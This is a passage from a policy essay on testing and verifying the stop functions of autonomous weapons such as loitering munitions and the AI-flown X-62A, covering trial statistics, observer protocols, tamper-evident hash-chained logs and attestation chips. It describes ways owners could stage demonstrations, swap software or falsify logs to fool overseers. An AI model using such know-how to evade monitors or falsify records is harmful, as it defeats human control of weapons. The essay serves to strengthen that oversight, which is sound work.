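- The strategy must include simulation of "infrequent and dangerous conditions".
- Testers must keep back some test data that the developers never see. The equivalent for a stop function would be a set of faults that neither the developers nor the operators know about in advance.
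- After fielding, testers must support monitoring of the system, with examples that include automated "disengage systems" and ways to go back to an earlier version.

The manual lists combinatorial testing, the family of methods behind the six combinations above, among the techniques testers should use. But it gives outsiders no figure for the number of trials, the time limit or the reliability of a stop. Its passage on reporting is one sentence that refers testers to two other documents.

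The manual also leaves out some of the systems outsiders may worry about most: generative AI and systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error. The department says it will extend the manual to these when test procedures for them mature. If the invented drone had learned to dodge air defences by reinforcement learning, its makers could not cite the manual as proof of proper testing.

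The Department of Defense's *Realistic Full Spectrum Survivability and Lethality Testing* (2024) incorporated and cancelled a 1999 memorandum on testing for electromagnetic effects, which would include jamming. A Department of Defense guidebook (2025) covers earlier tests, during development. It recommends assurance case arguments, adversarial testing and "runtime assurance", which usually means a simple monitor that takes over when complex software leaves safe limits.

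The closest model for a numerical requirement comes from test ranges. A missile or drone could stray during a test flight and hit a town, so it usually carries a *flight termination system*, which ends the flight on command or automatically. The Range Commanders Council's *Flight Termination Systems Commonality Standard* (2025), known as RCC 319, sets common rules for these systems on American ranges, including a predicted reliability of at least 0.999 at 95% confidence.

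By the formula, that would take 2,995 trials without a failure. No programme could afford to destroy that many missiles to test their self-destruct equipment, and the standard doesn't require it. A system counts as meeting the requirement if it follows the design rules, its components pass their tests and the whole system passes checks before flight. The design rules require that no single failure can block termination, with narrow exceptions for parts such as antennas. Each duplicate half of the system must have its own power source. Analysts must also show that the radio link delivers roughly 16 times the signal power the receiver needs, a 12-decibel margin. Testers expose sample components to harsher conditions than they should meet in flight, and those samples may not fly afterwards.

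The 0.999 figure is an engineering prediction, backed by long experience of launches and many tests of parts. A ministry could reasonably use the same kind of evidence for a drone's radio and controls. But it covers only the equipment, not the safety officer who has to notice that a missile has strayed. In a weapon with an operator, the operator is likely to be the least reliable part. If a ministry claimed 0.999 for a stop that depends on a tired operator, outsiders would be right to ask how it had estimated the operator's reliability.

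Outsiders should also ask which stop mechanism the testers used. On an American range, the range's own safety staff operate the termination controls unless the range grants a waiver. A film of a drone blowing up on command may therefore show range staff using the range's equipment. The version used in war might not carry that equipment, and its own stop command may be quite different.

Outside the United States, SSC's *Esrange FTS Range Approval Process* applies RCC 319 with minor changes at the Esrange Space Center in Sweden. Allies who test at each other's ranges could already read each other's termination reports without first agreeing on terms, but they would still need to agree on terms for reports on stop functions in weapons.

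### When an update cancels the result

A test result applies only to the software version that testers flew. A new release can make a drone slower to stop even if its programmers didn't change the stop function. Suppose release 4.3 of the invented drone recognises targets better but keeps its processor busier, and the drone now needs 4 seconds to break off an attack run instead of 2. At 50 metres per second, it travels another 100 m in the extra 2 seconds. The operator can now recall it only while it is more than 350 m from the target, so the published claim of 250 m is false.

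The Department of Defense manual warns that retraining an AI model on the same data can produce a different model. It also tells evaluators to consider what happens when engineers compress or convert a model to run on other hardware, so a result from a laboratory computer may not hold on a drone's chip.

The usual remedy is *regression testing*, in which testers repeat old tests after a change to see whether anything has stopped working. The manual requires test plans to specify when models will be trained and which regression tests will follow. It also tells testers to automate as much as they can, but they can't automate live flights with real operators. An army that updated its drones every two weeks and flew 59 trials each time would need more than 1,500 flights a year.

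Keeping the stop function in separate code would help with weapons that learn in the field, and it would also reduce this work. The software appendix to RCC 319 allows developers to put safety-critical software in its own partition, isolated from other programs. If they don't, all the software in the termination system counts as safety-critical and must meet the strictest rules. The appendix also caps processing time at 90% of each cycle when the system is busiest. A similar cap on the drone's processor might have exposed the problem with release 4.3 before anyone flew it.

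An owner can also argue that a new version is so like the old one that the old tests still count. The Range Commanders Council permits this for components under strict conditions. The older component must have passed full testing, not been approved because it resembled a third. The same rule would suit software, with each release compared to the last one that went through full trials. If the army instead compared each release only with the one before, ten updates that each delayed the stop by 0.2 seconds would together add 100 m to the stopping distance, though no single update would look important.

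The Coons–Reed bill would instead have testers look for new "operating states", presumably modes such as searching, attacking or returning. The Pentagon's test director could then order extra tests of any new or changed state. This is a reasonable way to save effort, but a change outside the listed states could still slow the computer that all the states share.

On the ranges, an unauthorised change to the design of a termination system automatically revokes its approval. Outsiders could similarly ask that a stop report lapse with each new release until the owner publishes a retest. Armies at war would find this hard to accept, because they may need to send out a fix overnight. A shorter retest, with a plain statement of how little it proves, would be better than letting an old report stand.

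### What a releasable report should contain

The ranges already require much of what a useful report needs. RCC 319 asks for the results and conditions of every component test, any analysis that replaced a test, serial numbers, and each failure with its remedy and the results of further tests. The list in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Support systems* (2012), for commercial launches, is similar and adds trends in failures. Engineers write these reports for safety officials who can send them back if something is missing. An outsider usually can't, so a report for release has to answer more questions in advance. It should include:

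- the exact claim, with all seven parts from the earlier table
- the test plan as it stood before the first flight, with the number of trials, the failures allowed and the definition of a failure
- the hardware model and software release, and how many drones, production batches and operators took part
- every trial that testers began, including those they abandoned or excluded, with reasons, since a flight that they called off for bad weather may be one the drone would have failed
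- separate results for each condition
- the delay that 19 in 20 stops stayed under, measured from the moment the fault appeared
- every failure, its cause, the fix and the retest, along with successes that looked odd (the ranges treat a result out of line with those of similar units as an anomaly even if it passes)
- the results that came from simulation, and how the simulator's predictions compared with live flights
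- any rule that the programme did not have to meet, and who excused it
- who ran the trials, who they answer to, and whether anyone from outside watched
- what the owner has left out, and why

The results for the invented drone might fit in a small table. The last column gives the reliability that the results in each row support at 95% confidence.

| Condition | Trials | Successful stops | Reliability supported |
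| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clear signal | 93 | 92 | 0.95 |
| Jamming | 59 | 55 | 0.85 |
| Spoofing | 20 | 20 | 0.86 |
| Busy operator | 59 | 59 | 0.95 |
| Four drones at once | 20 | 19 | 0.78 |
| Late commands, just inside the window | 10 | 10 | 0.74 |

A press office could truthfully announce that operators stopped the drone in 255 of 261 trials, or 98%, but a legislator with the table could also see that four of the six failures happened under jamming. The perfect score for late commands has the least evidence behind it, because testers tried late commands only ten times.

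The owner will want to withhold some details, such as radio frequencies and jamming strength, but it can black those out and still publish the counts. A reader would then know that jamming lowered the supported figure to 0.85, but not whether the jammer resembled what an enemy would use. For that, the reader has to rely on someone who has seen the full version and is free to say whether the trials were realistic.

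## Demonstrations in front of observers

Even a complete report is the owner's account of the tests. Outsiders who sit in the control room while the hypothetical loitering munition breaks off its attack can count the runs themselves, which makes it hard for the owner to hide failed ones. They may also see things a report would omit, such as an officer standing behind the operator and saying when to press the button.

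Observers can't learn from a one-day demonstration how reliable the stop is. By the formula for test reports, ten successes in ten trials support a reliability of only about 74% at 95% confidence, and less if the runs share a crew or an airframe.

Failures in a demonstration carry more weight than successes. If a drone stops 99% of the time, observers who watch ten runs per visit would see three failures on only about one visit in 9,000. If the report claims 99% and they do see three failures, they have good reason to doubt the report, or at least to ask what was unusual about that day. A visit is therefore more useful for checking a report than as a substitute when there is none.

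### The X-62A

The United States has shown an AI-flown fighter to the press. The X-62A VISTA is a two-seat F-16 that the Air Force Test Pilot School at Edwards Air Force Base in California uses for experiments. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory, AI programs flew it on 12 test flights against simulated opponents in December 2022. In September 2023 the aircraft fought its first AI-flown dogfight against an F-16 with a human pilot. The public learned of the dogfight in April 2024.

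In the official account, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, Kohler (2024) reports that pilots on board had "the independent ability to disengage the AI" but never had to use the safety switch during the dogfights. This reflects well on the AI's flying, but it also means the dogfights did not test whether the switch works, which is what an outsider would want to know.

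The rest of the evidence was thin. *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024), from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was a short announcement. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, Lt. Col. Ryan Hefron, DARPA's manager for the project, told reporters that the outcomes of the dogfights were classified. He and a colleague did describe the kinds of fight, including head-on encounters and some that began with one aircraft at a disadvantage. In earlier remarks that SpaceWar published, Hefron said that live flights differed somewhat from simulation but did not say how.

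Even the number of flights is unclear. Kohler gives 21 test flights in total, but the magazine reports 21 flights before the dogfights began. Without the number of dogfights, readers can't tell whether "never had to use the switch" covers five encounters or fifty.

On 2 May 2024 Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, rode in the front seat of an AI-controlled fighter jet during a mock dogfight. The Associated Press and NBC were allowed to watch on the condition that they report nothing until it was over, according to the AP story carried by PBS, *An AI-controlled fighter jet took the Air Force leader*. Neither Kendall nor the safety pilot touched the controls during the flight, according to Hatch and Kozaitis in *AF Secretary Kendall experiences VISTA of future flight test at Edwards*. Kendall said afterwards that he would trust the AI to decide whether to launch weapons, but an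 hour's flight is limited evidence for that. The flight showed that nobody needed to stop the AI. The reporters could have learned whether it could be stopped if the safety pilot had switched it off halfway through, at a moment they chose.

The aircraft also has an older safeguard that Kohler doesn't mention, a system of "safety trips" that monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft nears one, the system disengages the experimental software, steadies the aircraft and gives control to the safety pilot. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, told The Air Current that after a trip "things still look like they're going bad initially". Observers ought to know this beforehand, since a stop that is working properly may look alarming.

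Engineers have published much better evidence about another safety function on the same aircraft. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe software that continuously checks whether a backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn, would still keep the aircraft inside its limits. As the margin shrinks, the software mixes more of that turn into the pilot's commands, and at the boundary the turn replaces them entirely. In September 2024 pilots tried to break the limits, for instance by pushing towards a ceiling of 22,700 feet and then a floor of 18,700. The software passed all 14 test points. The published curves plot the pilot's commands against the aircraft's response, including small overshoots of the g-force limits.

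Fourteen successes in 14 support a reliability of about 81%, if the test points are treated as independent trials. However, a human was flying, and the software keeps an aircraft within bounds rather than calling off an attack. The software's designers wrote the paper, which omits the exact design of the turn. Still, a function that someone has tried to defeat, with the imperfect results published, is much more convincing than a switch nobody has tested.

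### Newer aircraft

The X-62A has since flown harder tests. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a paper by an Air Force test pilot, listed what the aircraft still lacked, including real-world sensors, contested environments and opponents that don't cooperate. In April 2026, AI agents used a real infrared sensor to fly 27 intercepts in eight flights. D'Urso (2026) reported the tests in *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* when the Air Force revealed them that August. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) gives the same count, with a T-38 jet as the target, but doesn't give the number of attempted intercepts, so readers can't calculate a success rate.

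A parallel set of flights tested rules meant to keep autonomous aircraft within limits that a user sets, according to the Air Force release in EIN Presswire's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*. The passage doesn't include the results of those tests, which an outsider interested in control would want most.

The Air Force is also moving from one special aircraft to ordinary ones. In July 2026, DARPA (2026) announced that an AI agent had flown a standard F-16 with an add-on kit that lets the pilot move between human and AI control "with the flip of a switch". According to the U.S. Air Force, a pilot sits in the cockpit to monitor the AI.

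An uncrewed aircraft has no cockpit switch, so a stop order has to arrive by radio and can fail if the signal is jammed or the link is lost. The American company Anduril has released a film of its uncrewed YFQ-44A flying with an inert missile. The Aviationist (2026) describes control-room footage of people operating the aircraft and giving it tasks. Anduril chose the footage, and even a film of a successful recall would show only one success under conditions the company picked.

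### A protocol for a demonstration

A better demonstration would give the observers some of the choices that owners usually keep. For the invented drone, it could run as follows.

1. The owner and the observers agree the claim in writing, with all seven parts, the number of runs and the definition of a failed stop.
2. The observers pick drones by serial number from the stock of a unit that uses them. Technicians record the software release.
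3. The observers pick operators from the duty roster that week.
4. The observers draw the conditions by lot from a list like the earlier test matrix, and they choose the moment when something goes wrong. A test engineer then introduces the fault out of the operator's sight.
5. In at least one run, testers jam the control link during the attack run itself. The owner has already written down what the drone should do, and the observers see whether it does.
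6. The owner publishes every run, with failures, cancelled flights and any condition it refused to fly. Both sides settle the form of this record before the first flight, when nobody yet has a bad result to negotiate over.

The drones carry no live warhead, and the target is a marker on empty ground. The range's safety staff keep their own means of destroying a stray drone, and a run in which they use it doesn't count as a successful stop.

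In the earlier example, the attack run lasts 40 seconds and the operator can save the target only if the fault appears in the first 17. If observers pick the moment of the fault at random, the stop should come too late in more than half of the runs. The owner passes if the late stops are the ones that the claim predicted. Ten timely stops in ten runs would be suspicious, because with the claimed delays that would happen in only about one visit in 5,000. The operators may have been quicker than the owner claimed, or they may have known what was coming.

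### What the choice of conditions is worth

Suppose the drone fails to stop in 20% of the conditions on the list. If the owner picks the conditions and knows which ones are bad, it can fly a hundred runs without a failure. If observers pick at random, each run has an 80% chance of missing the problem, so the chance of exposing it in k runs is:

1 − (1 − 0.20)^k

The table gives the result for this drone and for two better ones.

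| Runs that observers choose | Fails in 20% of conditions | Fails in 10% | Fails in 5% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 67% | 41% | 23% |
| 10 | 89% | 65% | 40% |
| 14 | 96% | 77% | 51% |

Five runs fit into a day or two. A two-in-three chance of failing in front of foreign officers would probably make most ministries fix the drone first or avoid holding the demonstration.

These figures assume that the drone always fails in a bad condition. If it fails there only half the time, the figures in the 10% column apply when 20% of conditions are bad. They also assume a long list of conditions. With a short list and no repeats, observers are somewhat more likely to find a bad condition. For example, if 4 of 20 conditions are bad, five draws have a 72% chance of including at least one.

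The owner will want a veto, sometimes for a good reason, such as an airliner nearby. But vetoes can make the observers less likely to find a bad condition. If the owner strikes out three of the four bad conditions, five draws from the remaining 17 will include the last one only 29% of the time. The observers could allow two or three vetoes and record each as a condition in which the owner has not shown that the stop works.

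Experts might prefer to choose the conditions themselves, since they know that jamming is more likely to expose a weakness than a light crosswind. But an owner can guess what experts will ask for and prepare for it, which it can't do with a lottery. Choosing half of the runs by each method seems reasonable. The 96% in the table doesn't apply to the 14 test points in the flights that Singletary and colleagues describe, because the test team planned them.

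### Signs of staging

A team can plan a demonstration in advance and still be acting in good faith. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (2022), a safety analysis for a flight test in which a neural network would control a wingman aircraft, specifies that the team will plan every scenario in advance, script some of them and try each in simulation first. Anyone flying two aircraft close together under experimental software should take these precautions. But a visitor may then be watching something the team has practised many times, and can't tell this from the flight itself.

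The easiest way to rig a demonstration is to choose a scenario that suits the drone, with clear weather, one drone per operator and a fault that shows early. Observers can detect this by comparing the scenarios on offer with the owner's test matrix and asking about the gaps. They can also ask how many runs the team rehearsed and whether it dropped any scenarios afterwards. Repeated cancellations are another clue, especially if the owner cancels because of wind or radio noise that units fly in.

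Special builds are harder to spot, because software is invisible from the outside and quick to change. On the X-62A, engineers have switched one AI agent for another in minutes, according to AFRL. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that they could load a new agent from laptops beside the aircraft, or sometimes after takeoff, so a check before the flight is not enough. Technicians can compute a *hash*, a short code that changes if anyone alters the software, on the demonstration drone before and after each flight and on a drone still with its unit. All the codes should match. A match proves little if the owner calculates the codes on its own equipment and is willing to rig it. Observers can make rigging riskier by asking, without notice, for a flight by a second drone from the same unit.

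Reaction times can show observers that an operator has rehearsed. If operators in the test report took about 8 seconds to notice a fault and the operator in the demonstration takes 2, he probably knew it was coming. Reaction times that hardly vary are also suspicious, because people are normally less consistent. It helps to include some runs with no fault, since a coached operator may stop a drone that is working properly.

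The last trick is a hidden second control. While the operator presses the button, somebody else sends the real command, or an automatic system ends the attack by itself. The X-62A's publicly known safety trips show why this can fool a witness. From the ground, an aircraft that levels out looks the same whether the pilot, the AI or the trip system leveled it. Observers can bring a receiver and log every transmission, but this won't reveal an automatic system on board, which needs no transmission.

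A better check is for the observers to disconnect the stop button on a run they choose, without telling the operator or the rest of the owner's team. When the operator sees the fault and presses the button, the drone should continue to the marker. If it stops anyway, something other than the button stopped it.

### Exercises and surprise stop orders

Ordinary training could supply far more runs than any visit. If six crews each practise one stop a month, they produce 72 results in a year, more than the 59 needed to support a claim of 95% if none fails. The same crews and machines would be used in war, and most of the flights would happen anyway. States are also used to hosting foreign officers, who attend certain exercises and demonstrations of new weapons under the Vienna Document, a European agreement on military transparency.

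But the unit records its own results, and its commander wants them to look good. Observers can attend 12 of the 72 drills, on dates they choose, and compare what they see with the unit's reports. If they see three failures in 12 drills while the unit reports one in the other 60, they have reason to doubt the reports as well as the drones. They also need to separate practice stops from safety halts, which staff call during any exercise and may announce over the radio.

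A drill is more realistic when the operator doesn't know that a stop is coming, but the response is slower. An operator who does know might notice the fault in 2 seconds and decide in 3. The command takes another 5 seconds to arrive and take effect, so the drone covers 500 m in total, and the operator can save the target if the fault appears in the first 1,500 m of the run. Without the warning, the original delays apply, and the fault must appear in the first 850 m.

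A surprise order from headquarters also tests whether the crew believes the order, which a fault on the screen doesn't. A careful operator may call back to check that it is genuine, which could take as long as asking a superior did in the earlier example, where the fault had to appear in the first 100 m. Crews that learn to obey any unexpected stop order at once will be faster, but an enemy could more easily deceive them with a false one. The owner could let crews act at once on orders that carry a code for the day, and the drill would show whether they can check the code under pressure.

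The date of a surprise drill has to be kept secret from the crews. They may well find it out if their commander knows it, so the observers could keep it to themselves and tell the commander only the month. By the same arithmetic used earlier for conditions, a unit that would fail on one day in five has a 67% chance of failing at least one of five surprise drills. Nobody should run these drills during real operations, where calling off an attack could get soldiers killed. In an exercise, the crew can know that the target is a marker without knowing whether a stop order will come.

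## Records that outsiders can check

An *audit log* is a time-stamped record of commands, system states and actions that the owner keeps for later review. Foreign observers can attend a few drills a year, but a drone can log every flight, including those in wartime, when a ministry is unlikely to invite them. How useful a log is to outsiders depends on what it contains and whether the owner could have changed it.

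To time a stop, a reviewer needs a log that shows when the fault became visible to the operator, when the ground station sent the stop command, when the drone received it and when the drone turned away. The log also has to include the software release and everything the operator did at the console. Here is an invented log of one attack run by the loitering munition from the earlier examples, flying at 50 metres per second.

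| Entry | Seconds into the run | Recorded by | Event | Distance to target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.0 | Drone | Attack run starts, software release 4.2 | 2,000 m |
| 2 | 8.0 | Drone | Drone leaves its planned course | 1,600 m |
| 3 | 9.5 | Ground station | Warning appears on the operator's screen | 1,525 m |
| 4 | 16.0 | Ground station | Operator points the camera at the ground ahead | 1,200 m |
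| 5 | 24.5 | Ground station | Operator presses stop, and the station sends the command | 775 m |
| 6 | 27.0 | Drone | Drone accepts the command | 650 m |
| 7 | 28.5 | Drone | Drone turns away | 575 m |

The operator first reacted 8 seconds after the fault began and pressed the button 8.5 seconds after that. The command took 2.5 seconds to arrive, and the drone turned away 1.5 seconds later. The whole stop took 20.5 seconds, within the 23 the owner claimed.

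Some of these figures are less certain than they look. The log can't show when the operator noticed the fault, only when the operator first acted on it, so the split between noticing and deciding is a guess. The entries also come from two clocks. If the drone's clock is one second behind, the command took 3.5 seconds to arrive, longer than the 3 seconds claimed. The total is still right, because the drone timed both the fault and the turn. The two devices should compare clocks before launch and log the difference.

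This fault was also easy to log, because the drone could detect that it was off course. If its software mistakes a bus for a tank, the drone won't detect a fault, and a reviewer will have to watch the video that the operator saw to find when the mistake became visible. The log therefore has to include the video. A U.S. Senate bill, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, would require records of target data, decision logic and operator actions, but it doesn't mention the times at which a weapon receives and obeys a command.

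### How a chain of hashes exposes an edit

A hash, the short code used earlier to compare the software on two drones, can be computed from any data. *AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021), a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, uses the Book of Genesis as an example. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns the book's 39,808 words into a 64-character code. Changing one letter of the text would produce a completely different code, and nobody can work out the text from the code.

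A *hash chain* links the entries of a log by using each entry's code to calculate the next one. In a toy version, the previous code is multiplied by 7, the time of the entry in tenths of a second is added, and only the last three digits are kept. The chain starts from 42, for release 4.2. Entry 1 gives 42 × 7 + 0 = 294, and entry 2 gives 294 × 7 + 80 = 2,138, which becomes 138.

An officer who wants to protect the operator could change the recorded time of the button press from 24.5 seconds to 22.5, which would make two seconds of the operator's delay look like radio delay.

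| Entry | Time | Original code | Code after the edit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.0 | 294 | 294 |
| 2 | 8.0 | 138 | 138 |
| 3 | 9.5 | 061 | 061 |
| 4 | 16.0 | 587 | 587 |
| 5 | 24.5, changed to 22.5 | 354 | 334 |
| 6 | 27.0 | 748 | 608 |
| 7 | 28.5 | 521 | 541 |

Every code from entry 5 on has changed, so a reader who knows that the last code was 521 can tell that somebody has altered the log. With a rule this simple, the officer could get back to 521 by also changing the last time to 26.5 seconds, although the log would then show the drone turning before it accepted the command. Nobody knows a practical way to do this with a sound hash function. Mittelsteadt warns that researchers have found serious flaws in hash functions before, including some from reputable bodies, so the owner needs a plan for replacing its hash function.

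The chain doesn't stop an owner from editing the log and recalculating all the later codes, which takes a computer a fraction of a second. The edited log is then consistent and ends in 541. The reader can catch the change only if 521 is already recorded somewhere the owner can't reach.

### Depositing the code now and revealing the record later

An owner can put the last code out of its own reach while keeping the log itself secret.

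1. Before the first flight, the owner and the outsiders agree on a hash function and a deadline, such as one hour after landing.
2. After each flight, the owner calculates the last code of the log and publishes it or deposits it with somebody else.
3. The owner keeps the log.
4. Some months later, the outsiders choose a flight and ask for its log.
5. They recalculate the codes. If the last one matches the deposit, the log is the one that existed at the time.

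The deadline matters because the deposit proves only that the log existed by the time the code arrived. An owner who had a week to make the deposit could rewrite the log first and deposit the code of the new version. Each flight's log should also begin with the last code of the flight before it, so that the owner can't later remove a whole flight's log without breaking the chain.

Engineers who keep records of civilian AI have built most of the parts needed for records that outsiders can check. *NovaFabric* (2026) describes a system that seals the records of AI agents with digital signatures, time stamps from a trusted service and a separate log of hashes for each customer. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) covers when software can safely report that it has stored a record of a decision, and how to recover the record afterwards. A drone would need to treat that point differently,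 because waiting to save its log before turning away would lengthen its stopping distance. The system in that paper also has no outside witness, which states would need most.

The closest working model for rivals comes from nuclear arms control. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) describes a prototype in which the United States and Russia would send each other a code whenever they moved, repaired or dismantled a warhead. The prototype hashes each record with an American function and a Russian one and joins the results. A forger would have to break both functions, so neither country has to trust the other's.

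Perry's prototype also lets the owner reveal part of a record. It hashes each field separately and then combines the results into one code. The drone's owner could use the same method to show the times in the log and the software release while withholding the video and the location. The owner would have to mix a long random number into each field before hashing it. Otherwise a rival could discover a withheld software release by hashing "4.1", "4.2" and "4.3" in turn until one matched.

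The owner might not have to reveal any field. The prototype attaches a *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows that hidden data obey a rule and discloses nothing else about them. In principle, a ministry could use one to prove that a stop took less than 23 seconds without revealing the log. In the warhead tests, a computer checked each proof in less than a tenth of a second but took about 37 minutes to produce it, which is fast enough for an audit but too slow for use during a battle.

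### The Gubrud–Altmann proposal

The most detailed plan for sealing records of attacks is in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013), a working paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, an association of scholars who want limits on military robots. Gubrud and Altmann had in mind a treaty that banned autonomous weapons but allowed remotely controlled ones. Inspectors could not check such a ban by examining drones, because turning one kind into the other might be "as simple as throwing a (software) switch". So they proposed checking, after an attack, that a person had ordered it.

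In Gubrud and Altmann's proposal, the operator's console would record the video and data on the screen, a camera view of the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and codes identifying the operator and the responsible commander. The state would keep this record. A "glass box", whose hardware and software anybody could examine, would store a hash of the record from just before the order to fire, along with the time of the order. The hash and the time together would form a "use of force identifier". The console would send this identifier to a second glass box on the weapon, which would record when the weapon fired.

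Inspectors from a treaty organisation would download the identifiers during visits and check that the boxes worked. If somebody later alleged that a weapon had acted alone, the state would produce its record and the organisation would compare the hashes. If the weapon's box contained the identifier and the order time was earlier than the firing time, this would be evidence that the console and the weapon were in contact and that the order came first.

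The plan covers only orders to attack. To prove that it can stop attacks, a state would also need the boxes to seal the stop command and the moment when the drone turned away. Contact at launch is weak evidence of contact 30 seconds later, so the box on the drone could log a signal from the console every second. That log would show a reviewer how long the operator could still call off the attack.

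Gubrud and Altmann wrote that a thief who stole the hashes would get "only strings of gibberish". This seems too optimistic, because the time of each order is stored with its hash, and an enemy would want to know when each console fired. An owner could hide the times by combining a day's hashes into one and depositing only that.

*Verification Is Possible* (Altmann, 2024) updated the plan. Altmann suggested that the organisation choose attacks to check at random, or when something looked suspicious, and ask for the records after a delay of months, though probably not much more than a year. He thought the cost would be negligible because armed forces already routinely record their remote attacks. He also proposed a version that needs no treaty, in which a trusted intermediary holds the hashes and confirms on request that a recording is genuine. He called the lack of political will the main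 obstacle. A check months later might satisfy a legislator, but it would not help a rival with minutes to decide whether an attack was deliberate.

### Objections and new drafts

In *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, Gubrud and Altmann expected the records, together with inspections and national intelligence, to deter violations. By 2024 Altmann was more cautious and wrote that possible ways of cheating still needed systematic study.

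Nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that any trained expert can repeat. Neutron readings, for example, distinguished two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and SS-25, that looked identical from outside. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026), who work at an American national laboratory, see no comparable way to detect harmful AI behaviour in advance. A stop log avoids part of this problem because it measures delays after the event, and a reviewer can subtract one time from another without understanding the targeting software, though the times still come from the owner's own instruments.

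Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, would rely more on evidence that the owner does not control. Investigators can take apart crashed drones, and sensors can detect reactions too fast for a human or swarms too large for the available operators. These signs can mislead, since drones following a programmed satellite-navigation route could look much like a controlled swarm. They are also better at showing that no human was involved than at showing when a system was stopped.

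Diplomats negotiating a text on autonomous weapons in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, have argued over whether to ask for records at all. In January 2026, Human Rights Watch objected in its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) that the latest version had dropped a call for the effects of these weapons to be "predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable". By August, paragraph 39(c) contained a similar requirement, which the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) welcomed as part of the rules against indiscriminate attacks. In September, Human Rights Watch (2026) asked states to keep it. Traceability is only a goal, however, and a state could claim to meet it with logs that no outsider sees.

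### Tying a log to the tested software

A genuine log does little to support a test report if the drone was running different software from the version tested. Attestation, a device's signed statement of what software it is running, can link the log to the test report.

1. Before the trials, testers calculate a hash of release 4.2 and deposit it.
2. When a crew switches on a drone, a security chip inside hashes the software as it loads.
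3. After the flight, the ground station sends the chip a random number, so that nobody can reuse an old answer.
4. The chip signs three things together: the software hash, the random number and the last code of the flight log. It signs with a secret key that never leaves the chip.
5. A reviewer checks the signature with a matching public key and compares the software hash with the deposited one.

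If everything matches, the log comes from a drone that was running the tested release. If the drone was running release 4.3, the hashes differ and the reviewer knows that the old trials don't cover the flight. Mittelsteadt proposed using stored hashes in a similar way after an inspection, because an owner can change a weapon's software as soon as the inspectors leave. He also suggested fitting weapons with a device that periodically hashes their code and broadcasts the result, though a drone that broadcasts in combat may give away its position.

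All this assumes that the chip can be trusted. Somebody who copied its secret key could sign false statements on any computer, and the owner of the drone probably chose the chip and may have built it. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) discuss chips that could prove to other states that a drone keeps "a human in the loop". They suggest that rival blocs could each build a chip to the same specification and have the device lock itself if the two chips give different results. This would work better in a data centre than in a weapon, because a rival whose chip could lock an American drone could disable it in battle, which the White House memorandum forbids.

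Inspectors could instead take finished chips apart. Aarne and Petrie calculate that examining one chip in every thousand would give a 63% chance of catching at least one from a batch of 1,000 compromised chips. An army that needed only 100 doctored drones for a surprise attack would face about a 10% risk of detection.

The chip also has to be connected to the computer that flies the drone. Otherwise, it could accurately report software that controls nothing while a second, hidden computer does the flying. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) says it is difficult to ensure that such a chip is part of a military system. Aarne and Petrie ask how anyone could stop the owner from swapping the chip for an unrestricted one once war begins, and they describe the whole idea as "quite speculative".

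Past treaties offer limited help here. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024) reports that the United States and Russia mostly checked the neutron detectors they used under the New START nuclear treaty by seeing whether they responded to a test source, and did little or nothing to look for tampering in the detectors' software. A drone's recorder is more complicated, and the drone's owner would be reluctant to let a rival take it apart.

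### What a sealed record can still hide

A hash can show that a log has not changed since the hash was deposited, but not that the log was true. A ministry could generate an entire flight in a simulator and deposit the hash on time. Perry argues that countries have good reason to keep accurate warhead inventories, because false records could lead them to lose track of a real weapon and foreign satellites might expose the deception. The argument is weaker for stop logs, since shortening a recorded reaction time would not make a force lose track of a drone. But a force uses its logs to fix faults and train crews, so it would need to keep a true set for itself and a false one for outsiders. Independent evidence can help expose the false set. An ally's radar may have tracked the drone as it turned, or an enemy may have recovered a crashed drone with readable flight data. When the owner discloses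 its log of that flight, the log should match those records.

Stop logs record only the stops that operators attempted, whether they succeeded or came too late. If a drone attacks a bus and the operator never reacts, the logs will not show it. The state should therefore log every attack run, with video, and let outsiders draw a random sample from all of them. If operators missed a fault in 5% of runs, a sample of 59 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one such run. Reviewers would then have to recognise the fault themselves, which takes time and some knowledge of the target.

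Loitering munitions destroy their recorders when they hit something. Altmann proposes that the weapon send its data to the control station before the attack, and that the station calculate both hashes. This preserves the data but puts both halves of the record in one place, so outsiders can no longer check the station's record against a separate one from the drone. The method also fails under jamming, when outsiders most want to know what happened. The station can at least log the last moment of contact, and the owner can count every unexplained loss of contact as a failure. If operators send 40 stop commands, 34 drones report turning away and six go silent, the owner should report a success rate of 85%, not the 100% that leaving out the silent drones would give.

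Finally, if the owner chooses which records to disclose, ten good ones show very little, even if every hash matches. If the owner has deposited hashes for all its flights, outsiders can choose the records instead and treat a refusal as a failed check. The owner can still say that a fire destroyed a record, and in wartime this will sometimes be true. The agreement could allow for a small rate of loss, but outsiders should worry if the losses cluster around flights they had reason to ask about.

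### Who should hold the records

Video from a battle shows positions, tactics and faces, so the ministry will want to keep the full records itself, at least at first. Someone else can hold the codes, and outsiders should care most about who does, because anyone who controls both the records and the codes can change both together.

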